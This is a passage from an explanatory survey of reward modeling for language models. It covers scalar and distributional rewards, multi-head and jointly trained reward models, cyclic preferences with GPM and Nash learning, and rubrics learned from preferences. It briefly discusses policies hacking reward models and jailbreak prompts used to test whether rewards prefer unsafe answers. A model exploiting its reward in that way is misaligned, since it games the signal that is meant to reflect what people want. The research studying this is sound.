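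The probabilities may be spread out because B's raters disagree, or because the model was trained on too few similar responses to predict how people would grade them. The paper presents the spread as a measure of both, but nine probabilities can't separate the two causes. The paper also doesn't compare its predicted spreads with the grades that several people gave the same response.

### What a scalar model learns when raters differ

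In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a Bradley–Terry model learns when raters' choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything outside the model's input that affects them. Examples include the rater's income, the instructions the rater followed and the day of the week. They prove that the model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

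Borda count does not reflect how much anyone gains or loses. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the grant lose a great deal.

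The top-ranked response need not even be the one that most people prefer. In a second example, 60% of raters value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For response B, 90% of raters give it a value of 3 and the rest give it a value of 1. All raters value response C at 2.

| Response | Average value | Chance of beating the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.57 |
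| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 0.60 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.33 |

(The Borda counts include a comparison of each response with itself, which counts as a half.) A has the highest average value and beats each rival in a majority of comparisons, but B has the highest Borda count because it beats C so reliably. Best-of-N with this reward model would therefore return B.

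Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a scalar Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average value if raters' opinions vary in the same way around each response's average. The model's ranking can differ from the ranking by average value when some responses divide raters more than others.

No method can fully fix this from choices alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value response B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. B is better than A on average in the first population and worse in the second, yet exactly half the people choose it in both. Because the recorded choices are identical, neither a model that predicts a distribution nor one that predicts a single score can distinguish the two populations. To do that, the developer would have to ask people how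 strongly they prefer the response they chose.

### Using the spread to be cautious

A distribution can flag responses that divide raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one version that predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve for each response, and another that predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced values. The ten-value version resembles OPRM but counts a tie as half a win. Counting ties this way would raise the chosen response's chance from 0.63 to 0.76 in the three-grade example.

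They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The models could initially infer from the prompt which instruction the rater had followed, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite instruction. This makes the conflict in the experiment partly artificial. They then measured how much of the variation in predicted value came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of values predicted for each response. For the bell-curve model, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness data and 0.77 on harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower share shows that the model detected the conflict without labels for which instruction applied to each pair.

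They also collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The cautious versions in the table rank responses by their first-percentile score, which a response has only a 1% chance of falling below.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the unsafe answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
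| Bell curve, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution and then averaging it made the problem worse. The improvement came from penalising disagreement, which suits jailbreaks because the unsafe answer is both helpful and harmful. In the example with A, B and C, the same rule would rank A last, although A has by far the highest average value.

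These papers don't put OPRM or distributional preference learning to the harder test of training a policy. *Z-Reward* (Hoi, 2026) comes closer to that test with an image-generation system from the Chinese company Alibaba. A large vision-language model, the teacher, reasons about an image and predicts probabilities for its grades on a rubric. A smaller student model then learns to predict the same probabilities without writing out the reasoning. On Alibaba's own test set, the 27B teacher matched human preferences 89.6% of the time and the 9B student 88.6%. Training an image generator against this reward gave a net gain of 41.3% in human preference over the generator before that training. The reward is therefore usable, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain a single score of the same quality would have produced.

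### A separate score for each quality

A reward model can instead output separate scores for qualities such as correctness and coherence. Each score comes from a head, a small layer on top of the language model. Training minimises the squared difference between each predicted score and the grade the response received.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented ArmoRM, an early design of this kind, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started from an 8B Bradley–Terry reward model, froze it, and fitted one new layer to predict 19 ratings drawn from eight datasets. Most of these ratings rose with the length of the response, so they subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation. A small network, trained on pairwise choices, then weighted the qualities according to the prompt, giving safety more weight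 for a dangerous request than for a mathematics problem.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. It gained about 11 points each on reasoning and hard chat questions, and lost 2.5 points on easy chat questions. The original model stayed frozen, so ArmoRM could use only the features already in it after Bradley–Terry training. Those features evidently contained more information about quality than the model's single score did, which fits the idea that a scalar model loses information when it compresses a judgement. But ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings and ten sets of comparisons, which may explain some of the gain.

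Separate scores are useful for finding faults even if they don't improve the reward. *Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds side models for particular dimensions so that engineers working on search and recommendation can see which dimension a bad result failed on.

### Training both heads together

Ratings of separate qualities are scarce. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 rated responses, while collections of pairwise choices run to hundreds of thousands of pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, therefore trained both kinds of head on one shared language model. The loss adds two averages:

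loss = average of −ln σ(s(A) − s(B)) over the choices + average of the squared rating errors over the rated responses

The two datasets need not share any prompts. Training on the ratings makes the shared features capture several qualities, including some that training on the choices alone might have missed. The choices are far more numerous and help the model rank responses correctly from worse to better overall, which the quality head could not learn well from 20,000 examples. According to the paper's proof, if both tasks depend on the same underlying features, each label adds statistical information that narrows the range of plausible features, so both heads become less noisy.

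Zhang and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar data by training 2B reward models on one preference dataset, Skywork80K, and using them on prompts from another, Unified-Feedback. They kept only the HelpSteer2 responses that Skywork80K also contained, so the joint model got extra labels but no extra text. The reference reward came from a 7B model trained on Unified-Feedback.

They first trained a single-score model and a quality model separately and averaged their outputs. With PPO, this average beat two earlier methods for preventing reward hacking. In best-of-N, with up to 405 responses per prompt, it did worse than the single score alone because the quality model was weak. The jointly trained model beat all of these in both tests. Using only its single-score head worked about as well as averaging both heads, so a developer could discard the quality head after training and keep most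 of the benefit.

In a separate test of label accuracy, 2B models learned from 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, and the joint model also learned from HelpSteer2:

| Test set | Single score | Ensemble of three single-score models | Single-score head, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 72.1 | 72.8 | 76.0 |
| HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) | 73.4 | 76.8 | 83.2 |
| MT-Bench (unfamiliar) | 71.2 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

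The gain on HHH-Alignment is large, but on MT-Bench a simple ensemble did just as well. Joint training helped the quality head even more, raising its RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9 with a 7B Mistral model and 40,000 pairs. The paper's claim that a 7B model can outperform a 70B one is true, but only by 0.2 points (89.0 to 88.8). The comparison with ArmoRM is more useful. An 8B joint model matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 on RewardBench's four main categories using 20,000 rated responses, while ArmoRM used 585,400.

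Policies trained on the joint model's single score improved too. With GPT-4o as the judge, their answers beat those of an ordinary reward model's policy on 75.7% of 500 prompts and lost on 23.8%. However, Zhang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, which removed the ordinary reward model's usual protection against hacking. When they repeated the unfamiliar-data test with the larger Mistral model, the ordinary reward model showed no clear hacking, though the joint model still did better.

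Training policies with the ordinary reward model raised their responses' scores for complexity and length but lowered those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With the joint model, all five scores rose. This is the hoped-for pattern, but the joint model's own quality head produced the scores, so they are not independent evidence.

### When extra heads add nothing

If raters who like a response give it high marks for everything, the separate ratings mostly reflect one overall impression. For example, if helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.9, either rating predicts 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the other. A second head can add only the remaining 19%, some of which is rater noise.

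The proof in Zhang and colleagues' paper has the same problem. It shows that a high single score guarantees a minimum average quality score, minus an error term that depends on the part of the quality scores unrelated to the single score. The guarantee therefore loosens as the quality scores contain more information that the single score lacks.

Overlapping labels can still help a little, as repeated measurements of the same thing do. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues derived the pairwise choices from the HelpSteer2 ratings, so the choices added no new human judgement. Joint training still raised the quality head's RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8, although guessing would score about 50. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang, Xiong and colleagues varied the correlation between ratings to find when another head stops being worth adding.

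A badly learned head can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues tested a quality model on pairs written in the same style, where its scores for complexity should have been nearly equal. The gaps in complexity had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness, so noise about style could outweigh a real difference in usefulness. After joint training, the variances were 0.11 and 0.62. The balance between the two losses also matters. When the researchers gave the quality ratings ten times the usual weight, the single-score head performed slightly worse than an ordinary reward model. When they cut the weight to a hundredth, the quality head performed slightly worse than one trained alone.

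## Comparing two responses directly instead of scoring each

Raters usually see two responses side by side, but the reward models described so far score each one separately. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a person would choose the first. It can represent preferences that separate scores cannot, especially cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

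### Why scores cannot form a cycle

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because it would need s(A) > s(B), s(B) > s(C) and s(C) > s(A), which together imply the impossible s(A) > s(A). This is true of the Bradley–Terry formula and any other that predicts the majority will prefer the response with the higher score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, conversely, if there are no cycles and no exact ties, some set of scores puts every pair in the order that the majority prefers.

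A Bradley–Terry model fitted to a symmetric cycle learns nothing. Say 70% of raters choose A over B, 70% choose B over C and 70% choose C over A, and raters compare each pair equally often. The three score gaps, s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A), add up to zero. A pair with gap d contributes the loss

f(d) = −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d)

This curve bends upwards everywhere, so the average of f over the three gaps is at least f of the average gap, which is f(0). The average reaches that minimum only when all three gaps are zero. The fitted model therefore gives every pair a probability of one half, and its loss is 0.69, the same as for coin flips. The argument works for a cycle of any strength.

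If raters compare some pairs more than others, the fitted scores can predict preferences worse than a coin flip would. If nobody had compared C with A, the fit would score A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C, and so predict that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted scores depend on which responses were compared in the training data. With unlimited data on every pair, a preference model avoids this problem because it learns each pair's probability separately.

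### The General Preference Model

The most direct design feeds both responses into one language model and trains it to predict the rater's choice. Such a model can change its answer when the responses swap places. It is also slow with many candidates, since comparing every pair among 30 responses takes 435 passes through the model, or 870 if the developer tests both orders.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model (GPM). It reads each response once, together with the prompt, and outputs a short list of numbers, an embedding, where a scalar model would output one score. The embedding v(i) of response i has 2k numbers, arranged in k pairs. GPM compares two responses with

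s(i, j) = v(i)ᵀ R v(j)

P(i over j) = σ(s(i, j))

R is a matrix with k copies of the block below along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |

For a single block and two embeddings (a, b) and (c, d), the formula is s = bc − ad. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of s, a property known as skew-symmetry. The probabilities of the two outcomes therefore add to one, and a response ties with itself.

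Training uses the ordinary logistic loss, with s(chosen, rejected) in place of the difference between two scores. Zhang and colleagues also scale each embedding to length 1 and add a small layer that uses the prompt to set the weight of each pair of numbers.

GPM needs 30 passes for 30 candidates, as many as a scalar model, and each comparison then takes only 2k multiplications. But it processes each response separately, so it cannot check a claim in one against the other.

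By the expressiveness theorem, embeddings can reproduce any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of n responses. Let L(i, j) be the log-odds that i beats j, ln(P / (1 − P)), so that L(j, i) = −L(i, j). Each response gets n pairs of numbers. For response i, the first number is 1 in the i-th pair and 0 in all the others, and the second number in the l-th pair is L(i, l)/2. When GPM compares i with j, the bc terms add up to L(i, j)/2 and the ad terms to L(j, i)/2, which is −L(i, j)/2. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives L(i, j).

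This construction needs 2n numbers for n responses. A second theorem reduces that to n when n is even. Zhang and colleagues' models used only two to eight numbers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that models of that size can fit every pattern among many responses.

### A cycle on a circle

With one pair of numbers and length 1, each response is a point on a circle, and the formula becomes s(i, j) = sin(θ(i) − θ(j)), where θ is the response's angle. Put C at 0 degrees, B at 120 and A at 240:

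| Comparison | Difference in angle | s | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with C | 120° | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| A with B | 120° | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| C with A | −240°, the same as 120° | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Each response beats its predecessor on the circle about 70% of the time, which reproduces the cycle that Bradley–Terry could not represent. When all the responses lie within the same half of the circle, the one with the larger angle is always favored, and GPM produces an ordinary ranking. If embeddings can have any length, Bradley–Terry is an exact special case, because setting v = (1, r), where r is the response's score, gives bc − ad = r(i) − r(j).

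The circle also shows a weakness. Suppose a fourth response beats A, B and C. It would have to lie less than 180 degrees ahead of all three at once, which is impossible because they are spread evenly around the circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer embeddings can handle some such cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle that leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. They propose a hybrid that adds a scalar score:

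s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ R v(j)

If the fourth response scores 2 and the others score 0, it beats each of them at least 73% of the time, because the cyclic term here can't exceed 1.

### What to aim for when nothing is best

With a scalar reward model, the policy should aim for the highest score. In a cycle, every response loses to some other response. Munos and colleagues therefore treat training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the preference model gives the probability that each one wins. The goal is the policy π whose worst result against any rival π′ is as good as possible:

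maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Both sides of the game have the same options, so the best result either side can guarantee is one half. If both use the same policy and it guarantees this result, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy.

In the three-response cycle, let the policy answer A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c.

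| Rival's answer | Policy's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.7c |
| Always B | 0.7a + 0.5b + 0.3c |
| Always C | 0.3a + 0.7b + 0.5c |

The three chances add up to 1.5, so their average is 0.5 and the lowest of them can reach 0.5 only if all three equal 0.5. Setting the first to 0.5 gives b = c, and setting the second to 0.5 gives a = c, so the solution is one third each. A rival that mixes its answers gains nothing, because its result is an average of the three rows. A policy that always answered A would win only 30% of the time against C.

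Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats each of the others by majority vote. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The Nash policy always gives the fourth response. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would also rank it first, despite the cycle.

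The two methods can also disagree when there is no cycle. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' three-response example of hidden differences between raters, Bradley–Terry ranked B first, but the Nash policy would always answer A, because a majority prefers A to each of the other two responses. However, the majority's choice can also be a response that helps most people slightly and hurts a few badly. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' college admissions example, a Nash policy choosing between mentioning the Pell Grant and omitting it would always omit it.

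Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash equilibrium better reflects a divided population. They describe three groups whose strong preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, the Nash policy gives two of the responses 34.3% of the time each and the third 31.3%. A policy that only maximises the Bradley–Terry score always gives the same response, and it switches to a different one if the first group becomes slightly larger than the others. But this comparison leaves out the KL penalty. The highest and lowest scores differ by only about 0.04. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy that gives the three responses equally often, the optimal scalar policy gives the highest-scoring response only 1.5 times as often as the lowest-scoring one.

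### Learning by self-play

In practice, researchers search for the equilibrium by training a policy against versions of itself. In each round, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) samples several responses to a prompt and estimates each one's chance of beating the current policy. It then multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × that chance), where η sets the step size, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

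Suppose the policy in the three-response cycle starts at 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. The chances of beating this policy are 0.50 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.58 for C, so C becomes more common. B then gains because it beats C, and A gains after that because it beats B. The policy can keep circling the equal mixture without settling on it. The average of all past policies does approach the equilibrium, but using that average means storing and running many copies of a large language model, which takes a lot of memory and compute.

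Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead has the policy compete against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that, in the game with a KL penalty, the latest policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in a simpler self-play method and adds a different stabiliser.

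In a text summarization test judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, summaries from the best of six Nash-MD settings beat those from an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. The worst setting won 28.4% of the time, and plain self-play won 48.9%. Munos and colleagues caution that this is not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because Nash-MD learned from a preference model and the RLHF policy learned from a separate reward model.

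### Cycles in one person and cycles in a crowd

A group of raters can produce a cycle even if each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one.

One person can also produce a cycle by switching criteria. Suppose response A is the most accurate and longest, C is the least accurate and shortest, and B is in between. A rater who can't see a difference in accuracy between A and B, or between B and C, picks the shorter response both times, so B beats A and C beats B. But the accuracy gap between A and C is large enough to notice, so A beats C. NVIDIA told HelpSteer3 raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses, which can produce this kind of cycle.

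There seem to be no direct measurements of how often one person's preferences form a cycle. Many datasets can't reveal cycles, either because they have only one pair of responses per prompt or because raters put the responses in a ranked list, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The nearest evidence is in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which finds that the typical rater in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, treats similar prompts inconsistently. That doesn't show that the rater's preferences are cyclic, and even an observed cycle could be the result of random mistakes. A rater with a fixed ranking who makes a random mistake in one comparison out of five will produce a cycle in 16% of triples, and coin flips produce one in 25%. To tell real cycles from random mistakes, researchers would have to put the same comparisons to the same person several times.

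Researchers have measured cycles in AI judges more thoroughly. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested models on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of these cycles probably come from the order in which the judge sees the responses, since *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that cycles correlate strongly with position effects. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), removing cycles from AI judgements improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, which suggests that most of the cycles were noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model's choices mix several consistent rankings, as a crowd's do.

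Chatbot Arena is the largest source of pooled human choices. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. A Bradley–Terry ranking kept the three models in that order 77.29% of the time, and the chess rating system Elo did so 68.24% of the time. The failures can't all be cycles, in which the third model beats the first, because the two methods failed at different rates on the same votes. Small samples also create false cycles. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, or about 200 per pair. At that sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so closely matched models can easily come out in the wrong order. To allow for this, the paper compares the real votes with 2,000 sets simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, which contains no cycles.

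Arena votes also pool many prompts. One model may win on code and another on essays, which can produce a cycle between models even if there is none among the responses to any single prompt. A reward model only has to compare responses to the same prompt, so Arena cycles would probably overstate the problem cycles pose for reward models.

Liu and colleagues study panels of at least three people whose rankings come from the Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But one cycle among hundreds of responses may involve only poor ones. The result also depends on the panel being finite. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen person ranks response i above response j with probability w(i) / (w(i)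 + w(j)), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so scores fitted to enough people would predict every pair correctly, even though small panels drawn from the same population keep producing cycles.

### Gains over Bradley–Terry

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. GPM got 100% of the comparisons right, while the Bradley–Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9%. In a cycle of three responses, a scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons right.

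On standard benchmarks, the gains are smaller and less consistent. The table gives the best result for each type of model, all trained on versions of the same Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | not tested |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | not tested |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
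| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues. The last two come from Huang and colleagues, who used the harder RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. GPM's advantage nearly disappears on this benchmark. The hybrid leads by 0.9 points with Llama, but its score varied between 70.0 and 71.3 when parts of its design were removed, so the lead is about as large as the differences between versions of the hybrid.

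Even the large gain with Gemma probably has little to do with cycles. RewardBench's pairs are separate, so a scalar model could in principle rank the two responses correctly in every pair. The extra outputs or the fixed length of the embeddings may have made the small model easier to train.

Results from policy training are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained policies by self-play against both types of model and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The GPM policies had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, but led in only two after the benchmark's correction for length. Although GPM preserves more of the structure of human preferences, its policies still showed the usual drift towards long answers. Their answers were longer in every comparison, in one case by 65%.

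Huang and colleagues report better results with the hybrid. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, their policy won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% with Bradley–Terry and 42.1% with GPM. Their training schedule changes the weights of the hybrid's two parts from round to round. In the first round, it doubles the weight of the scalar part and drops the cyclic part. By the third round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. The best policy therefore learned mostly from the scalar part, and the Bradley–Terry policy it beat did not use the same schedule. General Preference Reinforcement Learning instead uses GPM's comparisons as the reward in reinforcement learning.

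### The case for keeping one score

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure how far a set of pairwise preferences is from the nearest set that scoring each response separately could produce. When this distance is small, the difference between the Nash policy and the scalar policy is roughly proportional to it. The first step of their procedure for finding the Nash policy gives the scalar solution, with each response's score equal to its average advantage over the starting policy's responses. If cycles are rare and weak, a developer who trains a preference model and runs self-play will get a policy close to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced.

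Scores can also rank well while predicting the odds badly, and best-of-N needs only the ranking. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. These versions differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details alone. Correcting for this improved the predicted odds but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

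Another defence is to treat cycles as errors in the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation to preferences that are partly cyclic, and its data pipeline corrects or down-weights labels whose cycles contradict human-verified examples. On subjective prompts, the pipeline's mix of human and AI labelling reached 84% human agreement, compared with 76% for human labelling alone. This works well if the cycles come from mistakes, but if they come from groups of people who want different things, it removes evidence of the disagreement.

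Koriyama and Liang also question the goal of Nash learning, which they consider pessimistic because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. Games can justify that caution, because rivals can exploit a predictable strategy. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, estimate that over 70% of triples of professional players of the video game StarCraft II violate a strict form of consistent ranking. But someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding toast reads one answer and faces no opponent. In the symmetric cycle, A, B and C each win exactly half the time against the equal mixture, so randomising gives this person no better toast on average, although it spreads the three styles more evenly across many users.

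## Learning written scoring criteria from preferences

Scores and embeddings can predict which response people will choose, but a developer cannot learn what people wanted by reading them. A rubric is a list of written, often weighted criteria for a good response, such as "gives exactly the number of items the user asked for". A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion. A developer can read the list, delete criteria that make no sense and add missing ones.

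Experts can write rubrics by hand, but every new kind of prompt takes more of their time. Developers already have large collections of human preferences, so several teams now use language models to infer criteria from them.

### From choices to criteria

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) follows the usual procedure on a small scale. Eighty-seven people supplied requests from their own ChatGPT histories, along with facts about themselves. They compared two responses to each request, one written with access to the relevant facts and one without. The researchers built their reward model on 291 pairs in which the participant called one response much better.

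The researchers showed a language model ten of these pairs, with the choices marked, and asked for ten criteria that would explain the choices. Five rounds gave about 50 criteria, many of them the same idea in different words. Another pass merged them into about a dozen, such as whether a response assumes more about the user than the request establishes. They then compared the two responses in each pair on each criterion and fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices. For testing, they held out a fifth of the participants at a time and derived both the criteria and the weights from everyone else.

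The model predicted 72.8% of the held-out participants' choices. Always picking the response written without personal facts would have scored 55.0%. An AI judge scored 58.1% with no criteria and 59.6% when it was given the criteria but had to weigh them itself. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how much weight to give each criterion.

Other teams filter the criteria after the first step. A model judges the original pair again using the proposed criteria, and the team discards any that fail to reproduce the human choice. This removes criteria that are confused or favor the wrong response, but criteria can easily pass without reflecting the rater's reasons. For example, if the chosen response has 300 words and the rejected one has 200, "has at least 250 words" reproduces the choice even if the rater didn't care about length. Testing whether criteria predict human choices requires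 pairs that weren't used to write them.

### Criteria that models write unaided

A judge can also write its own criteria from the prompt, which avoids the expense of collecting human choices. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, usually four to six, without seeing the responses. Two experts worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

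Seven judge models then picked the better response with no criteria, with their own criteria and with the human ones. These are the results for three of them:

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven, human-written criteria beat the judge's own by 22 to 28 points. People did no better than the judges when using model-written criteria. Two annotators who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with the human-written criteria and 61% of the time with criteria from Gemini. The weakness is therefore more in the criteria than in the judge.

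Sampling more rubrics did not help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash improved with more human criteria, from 75.4% with two per prompt to 85.3% with eight.

In one prompt, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written criteria test the arithmetic instead, so a response that assumes 3% and calculates an answer scores higher under them. Across five methods for generating criteria, the lists recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the generated items matched no human criterion.

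### How Support Vector Rubrics works

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Support Vector Rubrics* that models write poor criteria because they describe a good answer in general, using qualities such as clarity and completeness that two close responses usually share. Their method, SVR, looks for criteria that separate such responses. It is named after support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two categories depends only on the examples nearest to it.

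SVR starts with 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reads each prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and proposes two to six criteria that the chosen response meets better. SVR merges near-duplicates into a bank that all prompts share. The final bank holds 1,024 criteria, averaging 15 words each.

To compare responses A and B on one criterion, the same model reads both side by side, gives each a pass or a fail, and then picks the better one. The score z starts at +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. It then goes up by 0.25 if the model picked A or down by 0.25 if it picked B, so z lies between −1.25 and +1.25.

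Most criteria are irrelevant to any given prompt, so a small network, the selector, reads the words of the prompt and gives each criterion a share, α. The shares add up to one, and most are exactly zero. Each criterion also has a weight, w, which is never negative and is the same for every prompt. The margin between the responses is

F(x, A, B) = sum over all criteria i of α(i) × w(i) × z(i)

A positive margin means A wins. Sun and colleagues fit the selector and the weights by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, here −ln σ(F), for each pair, with the chosen response as A. They add a penalty when the selector gives shares to criteria with nearly the same wording.

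Suppose a user asks for a short email declining an invitation, and SVR uses three criteria (the numbers are invented):

| Criterion | α | w | Verdicts | z | α × w × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing the user did not ask for | 0.5 | 2.0 | A passes, B fails, A is better | +1.25 | +1.250 |
| Keeps a friendly tone | 0.3 | 1.0 | Both pass, B is better | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| Covers every point in the request | 0.2 | 1.5 | A fails, B passes, B is better | −1.25 | −0.375 |

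The margin is 0.80, so A wins. If the human rater also chose A, the loss is −ln σ(0.80), or 0.37. Without the shares and weights, the three values of z would add up to −0.25 and B would win. B would also win if the model had passed B on the first criterion while still calling A better. The z for that criterion would fall to +0.25 and the margin to −0.20, so one pass-or-fail verdict can decide the comparison.

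After each round of fitting, SVR collects the training pairs it gets wrong or gets right only narrowly (those with a margin of 0.2 or less). For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B writes a new response meant to look plausible but be worse than the chosen one in some important way. SVR then takes the available inferior response with the lowest margin, adds it to the training data and generates new criteria to separate it from the chosen response. No person checks that the new response is worse.

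SVR then prunes the bank. It keeps a criterion if it has enough weight, if the selector uses it often enough, or if it bears on enough of the hard pairs. It also removes near-duplicates of stronger criteria. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds, after which 86 of the roughly 1,000 criteria were active.

SVR picks six criteria based on the prompt alone, so it judges every new response to that prompt by the same criteria. The margin still comes from comparing two responses, but the verifier can also grade each response separately. Separate grading scored 79.7% on RubricBench, against 82.8% for comparison, but is easier to use as a training reward.

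Sun and colleagues also tested what each part of the method contributes. Asking for criteria that describe a good response, instead of ones that distinguish the two responses in a pair, lowered the RubricBench score to 73.5%. Looking for new criteria in all pairs instead of only the hard ones lowered it to 77.6%. Weighting the six selected criteria equally lowered it the most, to 64.3%.

### Nearly level with human criteria

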